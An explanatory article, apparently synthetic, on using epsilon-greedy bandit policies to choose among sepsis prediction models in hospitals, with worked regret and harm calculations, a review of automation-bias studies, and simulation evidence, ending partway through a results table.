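# Epsilon-greedy exploration in clinical deployment: the risks to patients and the safeguards it needs

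## How epsilon-greedy chooses among clinical models

A hospital has five machine-learning models that predict sepsis, an extreme and sometimes fatal reaction to infection. Each uses a patient's vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the risk of sepsis, and raises an alert when that estimate is high. Nobody is certain which model works best on this hospital's patients, but the hospital has to choose one to score the next person admitted.

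Epsilon-greedy is a rule for choosing repeatedly among clinical models while learning from the results. Most of the time it uses the model with the best record so far. With a small probability, ε (epsilon), it picks a model at random to learn more about it. The rule comes from the study of multi-armed bandits, problems in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the design of "ethical" medical trials as the original application of bandits. Choosing among models instead of drugs is a newer idea, and the results in its favour come almost entirely from replayed records and simulations.

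### The rule

Each of the five is a candidate model (an "arm" in the bandit literature), and K is the number of candidates. After each decision, the policy receives a reward, a number that scores the result. For example, the reward could be 1 if the model's call on sepsis was right and 0 if it was wrong. The leading model is the candidate with the highest current estimated reward.

For each new patient the policy uses the leading model with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it makes an exploratory decision and draws one of the K candidates at random, all with the same chance. The leading model is in that draw too, so the full probabilities, as Kuleshov and Precup (2014), in *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, write them, are:

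- 1 − ε + ε/K for the leading model
- ε/K for each other candidate

With five models and ε = 0.1, the leading model scores 92% of patients on average and each of the other four scores 2%.

Liu, Downe and Reid (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandit Strategies for Non-Stationary Reward Distributions and Delayed Feedback Processes*, instead leave the leader out of the random draw and give every other option a probability of ε/(K − 1). Their options are models that forecast grocery stock, so their problem resembles the hospital's. Under their version, ε = 0.1 sends 10% of patients to a model other than the leader, instead of 8%. McClendon, Venkatesh and Morinelli (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Model Deployment*, apply epsilon-greedy to the choice among deployed models. They describe a randomly chosen "alternative" model, but their formula draws from all the models, including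 the leader. A protocol that gives only a value of ε therefore doesn't fully specify the policy, and anyone who has to approve one should ask for the formula.

An epsilon-greedy policy also needs a rule for how it starts. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) describes a version that first uses every candidate once, whatever ε is. McClendon and colleagues instead start from each model's recorded validation score.

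### Six patients

A smaller example has three candidates, A, B and C. It uses a high ε of 0.3 so that six patients are enough to show how the random draw works. Before the first patient arrives, A has made 5 calls and got 4 right, while B and C have each made 2 and got 1 right. The estimated rewards, Q, are therefore 0.800, 0.500 and 0.500, and A leads. For each patient, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1 and makes an exploratory decision if the number is below 0.3.

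| Patient | Random number | Model used | Reward | New estimate for that model | Leader afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.62 | A, as leader | 1 | 0.800 + (1 − 0.800)/6 = 0.833 | A |
| 2 | 0.91 | A, as leader | 0 | 0.833 + (0 − 0.833)/7 = 0.714 | A |
| 3 | 0.14 | B, by random draw | 1 | 0.500 + (1 − 0.500)/3 = 0.667 | A |
| 4 | 0.47 | A, as leader | 0 | 0.714 + (0 − 0.714)/8 = 0.625 | B |
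| 5 | 0.80 | B, as leader | 1 | 0.667 + (1 − 0.667)/4 = 0.750 | B |
| 6 | 0.22 | C, by random draw | 0 | 0.500 + (0 − 0.500)/3 = 0.333 | B |

The calculations use the update rule Q ← Q + (r − Q)/n, where r is the new reward and n is the number of times the policy has used that model, including for the new patient. The rule computes an ordinary average. If Q is the mean of the first n − 1 rewards, the mean of all n is (r + (n − 1)Q)/n, which equals Q + (r − Q)/n. (Kang's lecture slides give the derivation line by line.) The hospital has to store only Q and n for each model. The policy updates them only for the model that scored the patient, because it receives no result for the others. Slivkins calls this bandit feedback. Bandit feedback is an assumption that need not hold for prediction models, since a hospital can score the same patient with all of them.

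B takes the lead after patient 4 because of the draw for patient 3. If A had scored patient 3 instead, B's estimate would still be 0.500 and A would still lead, whether or not A got that patient right. When the lead changes, B's estimate is based on three calls and A's on eight, a difference that epsilon-greedy does not account for.

Exploitation means using the leading model to get the best result now, and exploration means trying a model in order to learn about it. Regret is the reward lost by not using the best candidate every time. After T patients, it equals Tμ* − Σμ(t), where μ* is the true average reward of the best candidate and μ(t) is the true average reward of the candidate that scored patient t.

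Suppose the true accuracies, which the hospital can't see, are 0.70 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.60 for C. Using B for all six patients would give an expected 4.8 correct calls. The sequence A, A, B, A, B, C gives 4.3, so the regret is 0.5. Of that, 0.3 comes from the three patients for whom the policy exploited A, which was leading even though B was better, and 0.2 comes from patient 6, for whom the exploratory draw landed on C. The exploratory decision on patient 3 added no regret because it landed on B. Because regret is summed over patients, it doesn't reflect that patient 6 got the weakest model partly so that later patients could get a better one.

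A policy that never explored would spare patient 6, but it might never retry the best option after one bad result. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, give an example with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and a starting estimate of 0.5 for each. If the weakest option is tried first and succeeds twice, its average drifts towards 0.7 while the other two stay at 0.5, so a purely greedy policy never leaves it. Epsilon-greedy avoids getting stuck by sometimes choosing a candidate at random. After t patients, each of the K candidates has had on the order of εt/K tries regardless of its record, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains.

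In the table, each of the six outcomes arrived before the next decision, but doctors may need days to confirm sepsis, so a real policy would rely on outdated estimates. A single decision can also cover many cases. Liu and colleagues assign a forecasting model to a store and keep it there for 50 items, and McClendon and colleagues choose one model for each incoming batch of cases. In a hospital, a similar policy could put a whole ward on the same weak model for a shift after a single random draw.

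The choice of reward probably matters more than either. If 5 patients in 100 have sepsis, a model that never raises an alert is right about the other 95, so it averages 0.95 under a simple right-or-wrong reward. That could well make it the leading model, and epsilon-greedy would then send nearly every patient to it. McClendon and colleagues use a different reward, which gives a model 1 only if its score rises from one batch to the next, so a consistently excellent model earns nothing.

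In this basic form, the same model leads for all patients. A contextual bandit also uses the patient's features, so one model can lead on the surgical wards and another in oncology. It still picks a model at random with probability epsilon.

### How much to explore, and for how long

The simplest policy keeps ε fixed, often at 0.1. Its weakness is that it never stops exploring. In the example above, once B has settled as the leader, a policy with ε = 0.3 still assigns a tenth of the patients to A and a tenth to C. It therefore loses 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.03 correct calls per patient for as long as it runs, so regret grows linearly with the number of patients.

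The obvious remedy is to let ε shrink. McClendon and colleagues list the schedule ε = ε₀/(1 + λt), among others, where t counts decisions, ε₀ is the starting value, and λ sets the speed of the decay. With ε₀ = 1.0 and λ = 0.01, the earliest patients get a model chosen almost entirely at random, and ε falls to 0.5 by the 100th patient and 0.1 by the 900th.

Schedules with a mathematical guarantee can be even more drastic. Slivkins states one with ε = (K log t / t)^(1/3), for which regret grows no faster than about t^(2/3). For five models, ε is roughly 0.61 at the 100th patient, 0.33 at the 1,000th and 0.17 at the 10,000th. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives another, ε = K/(d²t), under which regret grows only logarithmically. The value of d has to be smaller than the gap in true reward between the best candidate and the runner-up, and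 performance degrades quickly if d is not close to that gap. With five models and d = 0.05, ε is 1 or more for the first 2,000 patients, so every one of them gets a random model, and it doesn't reach 0.1 until patient 20,000. The hospital also can't know the gap in advance, because it is still trying to find out which model is best. These theorems describe how regret grows over a very long run, so they offer little assurance about the care of the first 2,000 patients.

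Decay also causes problems when there is drift, which is a change in patients, practice or equipment that alters how well a model performs. A policy that has almost stopped exploring collects almost no new evidence on any model except the leader. The running average also adapts slowly, because after 5,000 patients one more result can move Q by at most 1/5,000. Liu and colleagues propose a variant that keeps exploring and estimates each option only from a recent window of results. Kuleshov and Precup kept ε fixed in their experiments because an earlier empirical comparison had found no practical advantage in decay.

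Another option, which McClendon and colleagues mention but don't develop, is to adapt ε to the confidence intervals around each model's performance. The policy would explore often while the intervals overlap and less once they separate. This would change how often the policy picks a model at random, but not each model's chance of being chosen in a random pick.

### Where the exploration goes

Slivkins calls it a "big flaw" that epsilon-greedy's exploration schedule ignores the rewards observed so far. Two well-known alternatives use those rewards to direct exploration. Upper-confidence-bound methods add a bonus to each estimate that shrinks as data accumulate, and use the candidate with the highest total. In UCB1, the total is Q + √(2 ln t / n). Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each candidate's true reward, draws one value from each distribution, and uses the candidate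 with the highest value. Russo and colleagues compare methods on a case where options 1 and 2 have had 1,000 tries each, with 600 and 400 successes, and option 3 has had five tries with two successes. Option 2 is almost certainly worse than option 1, while option 3 might be better. Thompson sampling picks the three with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. When epsilon-greedy explores, it keeps trying option 2 as often as option 3.

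Neither alternative is a safeguard. On the same numbers, UCB1 gives totals of about 0.72, 0.52 and 2.14, so the next patient is certain to get option 3, because it has the least data. That is sensible for advertisements, but in a hospital it sends the patient to the model the staff know least about. More theory does not guarantee better results in practice either. Simple heuristics such as epsilon-greedy beat more sophisticated algorithms in most of Kuleshov and Precup's simulated settings.

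Unlike the other two, epsilon-greedy ignores uncertainty. It also ignores likely harm. The random draw works the same way for a patient in shock as for one waiting to go home, and a candidate whose errors are dangerous has the same ε/K chance of being drawn as one whose errors are trivial. The policy accounts for harm only if somebody includes it in the reward or places outside restrictions on the draw.

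### Choosing a prediction and choosing a treatment

Researchers apply bandit methods in medicine to two different choices. The first is which treatment to give a patient. Kuleshov and Precup used data from a 2001–2002 trial of treatments for opioid addiction to simulate how bandit algorithms would have allocated the patients, and with what results. *Deconfounded Warm-Start Thompson Sampling with Applications to Precision Medicine* (2025) uses records from NHANES, a large US health survey, and has the algorithm choose between blood-pressure treatment and no treatment. The reward is each person's calculated cardiovascular risk multiplied by a fixed factor for the chosen option, plus random noise. Exploration with real patients would mean giving or withholding the drug at random, and a patient could faint from low blood pressure, which the simulation does not model. Some trial designs include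 risk explicitly. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (2025) builds it into a Thompson sampler and applies the method to a Phase IIb trial in alopecia areata, an autoimmune form of hair loss.

At the hospital with five sepsis models, epsilon-greedy instead chooses which model's prediction the clinician sees, so the random draw affects the patient only through what the clinician does next. Suppose the draw assigns a woman to model C when B would otherwise have scored her. If both models put her on the same side of the alert threshold, her care will probably be the same. If only B would have raised an alert, the outcome depends on the staff. They may still recognise sepsis from her blood pressure and confusion, or they may be reassured by the lack of an alert and start antibiotics hours later. If only C would raise an alert, she may get cultures, fluids and antibiotics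 she doesn't need. Enough false alerts could also teach the staff to dismiss true ones, which would harm other patients.

The expected harm of the draw is roughly the chance that it changes the alert for the worse, times the chance that the clinician follows it, times the harm of the resulting action. Showing a prediction is less risky than assigning a treatment to the extent that clinicians catch the errors. How often they do has to be measured, and it presumably differs between an intensive care unit and an understaffed ward at night.

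That check will probably work less well under exploration. A doctor who has spent months learning how far to trust B has no such experience with C, and a score of 0.6 may mean a different risk on each. If the screen doesn't show which model produced the score, she can't adjust for the difference. And if the software automatically places an order once the score crosses a threshold, nobody reviews the score first, so choosing the prediction amounts to choosing the treatment.

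The clinician's response also affects the reward. When an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the record may count the alert as false. A model whose alerts prompt quick and effective action could therefore lose reward, and the policy would shift towards models whose alerts clinicians ignore.

### The Health xAI Implementation Framework

*Implementation framework for AI deployment at scale in healthcare systems* (Adnan, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Health xAI (explainable AI) Implementation Framework, which would build this kind of selection into a health system. The researchers work at the University of Oxford and were funded through a research collaboration at Oxford Health NHS Foundation Trust. The paper describes bandit learning in general but doesn't name epsilon-greedy or set an exploration rate.

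The framework has four components. In the derivation component, developers build the models. Each model produces a clinical value, based on its predictions and a predefined clinical measure, and a privacy output, such as how much of a fixed "privacy budget" it uses when it handles patient data.

The system uses a bandit to choose among models. It treats every combination of the available models as an arm, merges clinical value and privacy into one total reward, and either looks for the combination that scores highest or produces a ranked list. It also records the arms available at each step, the ones it selected and their rewards, and version control can turn this record into an audit trail.

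Validation applies methods that try to explain the selected models' outputs to clinicians. Models that fail are excluded from the next round of selection. In implementation, the models that pass are added to a master copy, and a central platform distributes them to individual sites. If a model later fails to meet a governance standard, removing it from the master copy also removes it from the sites.

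The audit history and the central withdrawal would be useful under any exploration policy. The reward needs more caution because it mixes privacy with clinical value, so a hospital that weights privacy heavily could prefer a model that misses more sepsis. Treating combinations of models as arms also makes the number of arms, K, grow quickly. Four sepsis models and three kidney-injury models make twelve arms, which leaves less evidence for each combination.

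It is less clear where the exploration would take place. Adnan and colleagues describe a static choice from a fixed set of candidates, which the system could make on stored data, but they also offer the framework for evaluating tools in real time. If the rewards have to come from live care, models must influence that care before the system can rank them, and therefore before the explainability check, which comes after selection. They report no trial of the framework on patients. They leave its effectiveness to future evaluation and comparative studies, and say it cannot solve problems such as regulatory approval and clinician training alone.

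## Counting the patients exposed and the harm done

A hospital can estimate much of the harm from exploration before it turns the policy on. To do this, it needs the number of patients, the share who have the disease, the values of ε and K, and a guess at how good each candidate is. The hospital figures in this section are invented, but the same arithmetic works on real ones.

### One year at an invented hospital

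The hospital with five sepsis models has 20,000 patient encounters a year, and 5% of them, or 1,000, involve sepsis. Its policy makes one draw per encounter, with a constant ε of 0.1. The leading model has a sensitivity of 0.85, meaning it raises an alert for 85% of septic patients. The other four have sensitivities of 0.80, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.45. For simplicity, suppose the leader really is the best model and holds the lead all year.

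Each of the other four has a 2% chance of scoring any given patient, so on average it scores 400 encounters a year, 20 of them septic.

| Model | Sensitivity | Encounters | Septic patients | Missed | Missed if the leader had scored them | Extra missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader | 0.85 | 18,400 | 920 | 138.0 | 138.0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.80 | 400 | 20 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Third | 0.78 | 400 | 20 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
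| Fourth | 0.70 | 400 | 20 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Weakest | 0.45 | 400 | 20 | 11.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Total | | 20,000 | 1,000 | 163.4 | 150.0 | 13.4 |

Exploration adds about 13.4 missed cases a year, and 8 of them come from the weakest model. Of the 20 septic patients whom that model scores, 11 get no alert, whereas the leader would have missed 3. Overall sensitivity falls only from 0.850 to about 0.837, so a manager who sees only that average would probably conclude that exploration does almost no harm, and could not tell from it which patients are harmed most.

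The drop may not be detectable in the overall figure. With 1,000 septic patients, the yearly sensitivity has a standard error of about 0.011, nearly as large as the drop, so the hospital has to break the results down by the model that scored each patient.

The general formula is:

extra missed cases = encounters × share septic × ε/K × sum of the gaps

A gap is the amount by which a model's sensitivity falls short of the leader's. The gaps here are 0.05, 0.07, 0.15 and 0.40, which add up to 0.67. The expected number of extra missed cases is therefore 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.67 = 13.4. Halving ε would halve this total, and leaving the weakest model out of the draw would almost halve it. If the draw leaves out the leader instead, as in Liu and colleagues' version, each alternative scores 500 encounters and the total rises to about 16.8.

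The 13.4 is a net figure, because an alternative model sometimes catches a case that the leader would have missed. If the models' errors are independent, about 22 septic patients a year lose an alert that the leader would have raised, and about 8 gain one. Real models use the same vital signs and probably miss many of the same patients, so both numbers should be smaller in practice, but the difference between them stays at 13.4.

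It is also an expected value. Slivkins distinguishes expected regret from realized regret, which depends on the random draws and rewards. The weakest model scores 20 septic patients in an average year, but any number from 11 to 29 would not be unusual.

Sensitivity does not count false alerts. Each alternative also scores 380 patients without sepsis a year, so an alternative with a false-alert rate 10 percentage points above the leader's would add 38 false alerts a year.

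### The same loss every year

By the end of the first year, the weakest model has caught about 9 of its 20 septic patients. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is roughly 0.26 to 0.66, so the hospital can be fairly sure that this model is worse than the leader. A policy with a fixed ε still assigns it another 400 patients in the second year, which is expected to add another 8 missed cases. After five years, exploration has added 67 missed cases, 40 of them from a model that the hospital has had good reason to reject since the first year.

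This is the linear regret that any constant ε produces, as *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) also notes. Here it is about 0.00067 missed cases per encounter.

In return, continued exploration gives the hospital a chance to detect when drift has made one of the alternatives better than the leader, but the evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose the second model improves from 0.80 to 0.90. Exploration assigns it 20 septic patients in a year, and an estimate from 20 patients has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the model's new advantage over the leader.

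### Letting ε shrink

If the hospital instead uses ε = min(1, 100/t), where t counts encounters, the first 100 patients all get a model at random. After that, ε falls to 0.5 at the 200th patient, 0.1 at the 1,000th and 0.005 at the 20,000th. The expected number of exploratory decisions in the first year is about 100 + 100 × ln(20,000/100), or 630, compared with 2,000 under the fixed ε.

Each alternative now scores about 126 encounters, and exploration adds about 4.2 missed cases instead of 13.4. The second year adds only about 69 exploratory decisions and half a missed case. The total still grows, but logarithmically with the number of patients.

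These savings assume that the policy has picked the best model, but it makes that choice on very little evidence. The hospital sees about 55 encounters a day, so the fully random phase ends within two days. That phase includes about five septic patients, one per model, and doctors may not have confirmed their diagnoses when the policy starts to favour a leader. Even at the end of the year, the policy has data from about six septic patients for each alternative.

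A sensitivity estimate based on six septic patients can easily be wrong. A model with a true sensitivity of 0.85 has a 22% chance of catching four or fewer of its first six cases. Its estimated sensitivity would then be 0.67 or lower, and the model with a sensitivity of 0.80 could be ranked first instead. That would result in about 50 more missed cases a year, far more than the smaller ε prevented. The mistake could also persist, because in the second year each alternative scores only about 14 encounters, with less than one septic patient among them.

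Auer and colleagues analyse a schedule much like the logarithmic one in the previous section, but with an extra constant c: ε = min(1, cK/(d²n)), where n counts decisions. They prove that, once the random phase is over, the probability of using any particular inferior option at decision n is at most c/(d²n) plus terms that shrink faster. The sum of 1/n over all decisions grows logarithmically, so regret does too. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that, under mild conditions, no policy can make regret grow more slowly than this in the long run.

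The result has conditions that matter in a hospital:

- Rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- Each option's expected reward stays the same throughout, so there is no drift.
- As before, the user needs a positive d no larger than the gap between the best option and the runner-up.
- The constant c is large enough. Auer and colleagues give c > 5 as an example.

The schedule ε = min(1, 100/t) doesn't meet them here. With five models and c = 5, it corresponds to d = 0.5, so the best model would have to beat the runner-up by 50 percentage points. The real gap is 5 points, and that is among septic patients only. If the policy counted only septic patients as decisions, d = 0.05 would make every assignment random for the first 10,000 of them, which is ten years' worth. (Without c, the random phase in the previous section was five times shorter.)

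A policy that counts every encounter does far worse. If the reward is 1 for any correct call and the models differ only in sensitivity, the gap in expected reward between the best two is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The random phase would then last four million encounters, or 200 years. Slivkins notes that the constant in another logarithmic bound can be arbitrarily large, depending on the problem, and sepsis seems to be such a problem.

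Auer and colleagues also tested their schedule in simulations of 100,000 decisions each, with two or ten options. When well tuned, it almost always beat the alternatives. But they found no value of c that worked reasonably well for all seven sets of options, so they searched for a good value for each set and gave the algorithm the true gap as d. Even then, it did worse when there were several inferior options, especially when these differed a lot from one another, because it explores them all equally. The five sepsis models also include several inferior options that differ a lot from one another.

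### Redrawing every hour

The calculations so far assume one draw per patient. Many monitoring systems recalculate a patient's risk throughout the stay, and the software might make a new draw each time. With hourly draws over a 72-hour stay and ε = 0.1, the chance that the leading model produces every score is 0.92^72, or about 0.25%. So about 99.8% of these patients get at least one score from another model, and about 77% get at least one from the weakest model, compared with 8% and 2% with a single draw per encounter.

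Hourly draws aren't necessarily more dangerous than a single draw per stay. Non-leading models produce 8% of all scores in both designs, but hourly draws spread those scores across nearly all patients instead of concentrating them in a few. If the weakest model misses a septic patient at 3 a.m. under hourly draws, the leader will probably score her at 4 a.m. and may raise the alert. Under a single draw, the weakest model keeps scoring her until she goes home. Because "8% of scores" could describe either design, the protocol needs to state how often the software draws.

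### What 400 patients without harm can prove

Suppose one of the alternatives scores its 400 encounters and nobody comes to serious harm. If the true probability of serious harm per encounter is p, the chance of seeing none in 400 encounters is (1 − p)^400, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.75%. Any rate up to about 1 in 134 is therefore reasonably compatible with the result, which isn't enough to call the model safe.

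By the rule of three, if n patients have had no event, the upper 95% confidence limit on the event rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rule assumes that patients' outcomes are independent and that the hospital would have noticed every harm by the time of the count, though some harms may take a while to notice.

At a harm rate of 0.75%, a model that became the leading one and scored 18,400 encounters a year would harm nearly 140 people a year. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without harm, which would take each model seven and a half years at 400 encounters a year. The shrinking ε makes the problem worse by giving each model fewer encounters, and 126 encounters without harm only rule out a rate above about 2.4%.

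For a harm that only septic patients can suffer, such as a fatal delay in antibiotics, the relevant number of patients is 20, not 400. With no events in 20 patients, the upper limit on the rate of that harm is about 14%.

### How a random draw turns into harm

McClendon and colleagues list "exploration cost" and "performance volatility" among the drawbacks of epsilon-greedy, and they describe exploration cost as a risk that weak models will "degrade user experience". In a hospital, the consequences are worse and vary greatly between patients.

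Because the draw ignores severity, some of the exposed patients will be in shock. If one septic patient in ten is in shock, about eight such patients each year will get a score from a non-leading model, two of them from the weakest. They have much less time than someone with a mild infection. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* cites earlier research that linked each hour of delay in antibiotics to higher mortality, with a 7.6% increase per hour in septic shock. This is an association, and patients treated late may have differed in other ways. Still, losing an alert plausibly delays treatment. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found that alert systems were associated with faster delivery of each recommended step in sepsis care, although the antibiotic results showed signs of publication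 bias.

Some of these harms are permanent, but the reward doesn't reflect that. A missed case may score 0 whether the patient recovers after a slightly longer stay, loses a kidney or dies. The next correct call partly offsets the miss in the model's average reward, but it doesn't help the patient whose case was missed.

Switching between models can also mislead staff even when no single score is badly wrong. Suppose a patient is stable, the leader scores her risk at 0.35, and another model, which scores every patient higher, gives 0.62. If the software redraws the model each hour, her chart might show 0.35, then 0.62, then 0.34. A nurse watching the trend would see a sudden decline and recovery that never happened. A change of model could also hide a real decline. With ε = 0.1 and hourly draws, the model changes about 11 times in a 72-hour stay. There seems to be no direct study of how clinicians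 react to such jumps.

If the screen doesn't show which model produced a score, staff may also trust an exploratory score as much as any other, so the harm depends partly on how often they notice that a score is wrong.

### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes the experiment that most resembles exploration, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the readers believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

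An epsilon-greedy policy produces a similar pattern, with a run of good scores from the leading model followed by a bad score from another model that looks identical on the screen. The effect may not be the same size in deployment, because the AI product was simulated.

Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases after a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice,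 an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The advice in the other three cases was sound, so the loss on the three with errors was presumably larger. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result depends less on the age of the model than on how physicians respond to confident mistakes.

Other studies are more reassuring. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a researcher playing the nurse, and an AI display that recommended drug doses for sepsis. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those where they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*,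 gave weak treatment advice to US critical care physicians in an experiment with 228 participants. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the advice, they would have done so in 31.8%. They therefore overruled much of the advice, but this comparison doesn't show whether they would have done better without it.

Both experiments concern sepsis, but the doctors in them were shown a recommendation they could reject. In the invented hospital, the main danger is an alert that never appears, and a nurse with 12 patients has no particular reason to question its absence. The unsafe doses in Festor's study were also extreme, and the doctors had already written down their own dose, were not hurried, and knew that the system had never been evaluated prospectively.

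Evidence on missed findings is thinner. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers went along with the AI in 70% of the cases where it overlooked an abnormality. This figure is at best a rough guide, because the analysis was exploratory and its percentages for false alarms add up to more than 100% (76% followed, 30% not followed). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a supporting experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people checking an AI's annotations were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort. Clinicians may likewise fail to catch a septic patient whom the software has missed, because finding one takes a lot of effort.

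Staff do not always catch what an algorithm misses. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested three products for detecting bleeding in the brain on the same 3,902 examinations. Of 176 confirmed bleeds, both radiologists missed eight that at least one algorithm detected. If only one algorithm flagged one of those eight, a random choice among the three would have determined whether anyone learned of the bleed.

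Studies in pathology report much lower rates. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found clear automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure appeared to make the bias more severe but not more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a change in frequency. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which the AI tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

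That result reflects well on pathologists, but the total was also low because the tool was rarely wrong. Twelve of its 120 errors, or one in ten, led to harm. Exploration increases the number of errors, and the weakest sepsis model gives the wrong result for 55% of the septic patients it scores.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that experts and people with more self-confidence were less likely to follow incorrect advice, so experience seems to help. Distrust alone may not be enough to stop people following it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

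The harm from the 13.4 extra missed alerts depends on how many of those cases staff catch themselves. Exploration would delay treatment for about nine more septic patients a year if staff let 70% of missed cases pass, as in the ultrasound study, but for about one if they caught 92%, as Festor and colleagues found for unsafe doses. For missing alerts, the number is probably closer to nine. A hospital could narrow the range by checking how often its own staff recognise sepsis when the current model has raised no alert.

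On-screen warnings might reduce the number of patients harmed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had students classify images of fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Students told how often the AI was wrong were less likely to follow its mistakes than students told how often it was right. In a later experiment, though, people who had AI support and a warning still made more errors than people who worked alone.

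*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more specific cue on 72 physicians. They saw the AI's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, and their scores rose by 7.6 percentage points on a set of cases where half the advice was wrong. Under epsilon-greedy, this display would have to change with the model. If it still showed the leader's sensitivity of 0.85 when the weakest model had produced the score, it would encourage physicians to trust that score too much.

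## What success in simulation does and does not show

The calculations for the invented hospital start from known sensitivities. Researchers who test bandit selection don't have those, so they usually replay old records. They feed stored cases to the policy one at a time, let it choose a model for each, and score the choice against the recorded outcome. Others build virtual patients and let the policy act on them. Both methods can show that a policy finds a good model, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens to patients during the search.

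### Finding the best model in stored records

The study closest to the hospital's problem is a 2026 preprint, *Multi Armed Bandit Based Adaptive Model Selection for Clinical AI Governance*. Its simulation replayed 3,000 admissions to US intensive care units, and a contextual bandit chose among several mortality models for each admission. The reward combined predictive performance, running cost and penalties for unsafe errors. The bandit received outcomes only after realistic delays.

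The bandit had lower cumulative regret than a single fixed model, a random choice, an average of all the models, or simple switching rules. Compared with the fixed model, it also had a lower false-negative rate with similar overall accuracy, cost less per prediction, and performed more evenly across age and sex groups. The abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so it doesn't show how many more dying patients the bandit would have flagged.

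The policy used fixed-confidence action elimination, not epsilon-greedy. This method tries the candidates until one is found inferior at a preset confidence level, then drops it. Epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε never drops a candidate, so its regret on the same admissions could be quite different.

If one model is best for every patient, using it throughout gives zero regret by definition, and no bandit can beat that. The bandit must therefore have beaten the fixed model because that model wasn't the best one under this reward, or because different models suit different patients. In the first case, the hospital could have had the same gain by choosing a better model at the start.

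The Oxford project behind the Health xAI Implementation Framework used far more data. According to the University of Oxford's *Healthcare AI has a trust problem*, the researchers encoded 6.8 million patient records from the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a British primary-care database, and trained eight families of models. They then ranked the models with three bandit algorithms. For predicting death, Thompson sampling chose the best model more than 75% of the time within 2,000 rounds. Random choice among eight candidates would pick it 12.5% of the time.

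The other choices did not affect patients because the simulation used stored records. If the 75% covers all 2,000 rounds and each round stands for one patient, up to 500 patients would have had a model other than the best. The invented hospital would reach 2,000 rounds in about five weeks.

All three algorithms produced the same ranking, which suggests the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of algorithm. It might still not hold in another population, because all three learned from the same source of records. The project also found simple models often matched or beat deep neural networks. Where candidates are nearly equal, picking the wrong one does little harm, but a hospital has little to gain from exploring. The Oxford researchers call for real-time validation inside NHS trusts as the next step.

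### How the comparison can decide the winner

McClendon and colleagues tested epsilon-greedy itself, but on two public datasets that contained no patients. They split each dataset into eight consecutive chunks and, after each chunk, trained a new model on all the data so far. Within a chunk, the cases came in batches, and each strategy chose which existing model would handle the next batch. The scores cover the last six chunks.

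In the census data, the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and performance was measured by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. In the bank fraud data, only 1.1% of cases were fraudulent. Performance there was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds rare cases without many false alarms. A model with no skill would score about 0.011.

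| Strategy | Census data | Fraud data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A/B testing | 0.6571 | 0.0545 |
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1 for census, 0.3 for fraud) | 0.6417 | 0.0690 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.6398 | 0.0529 |
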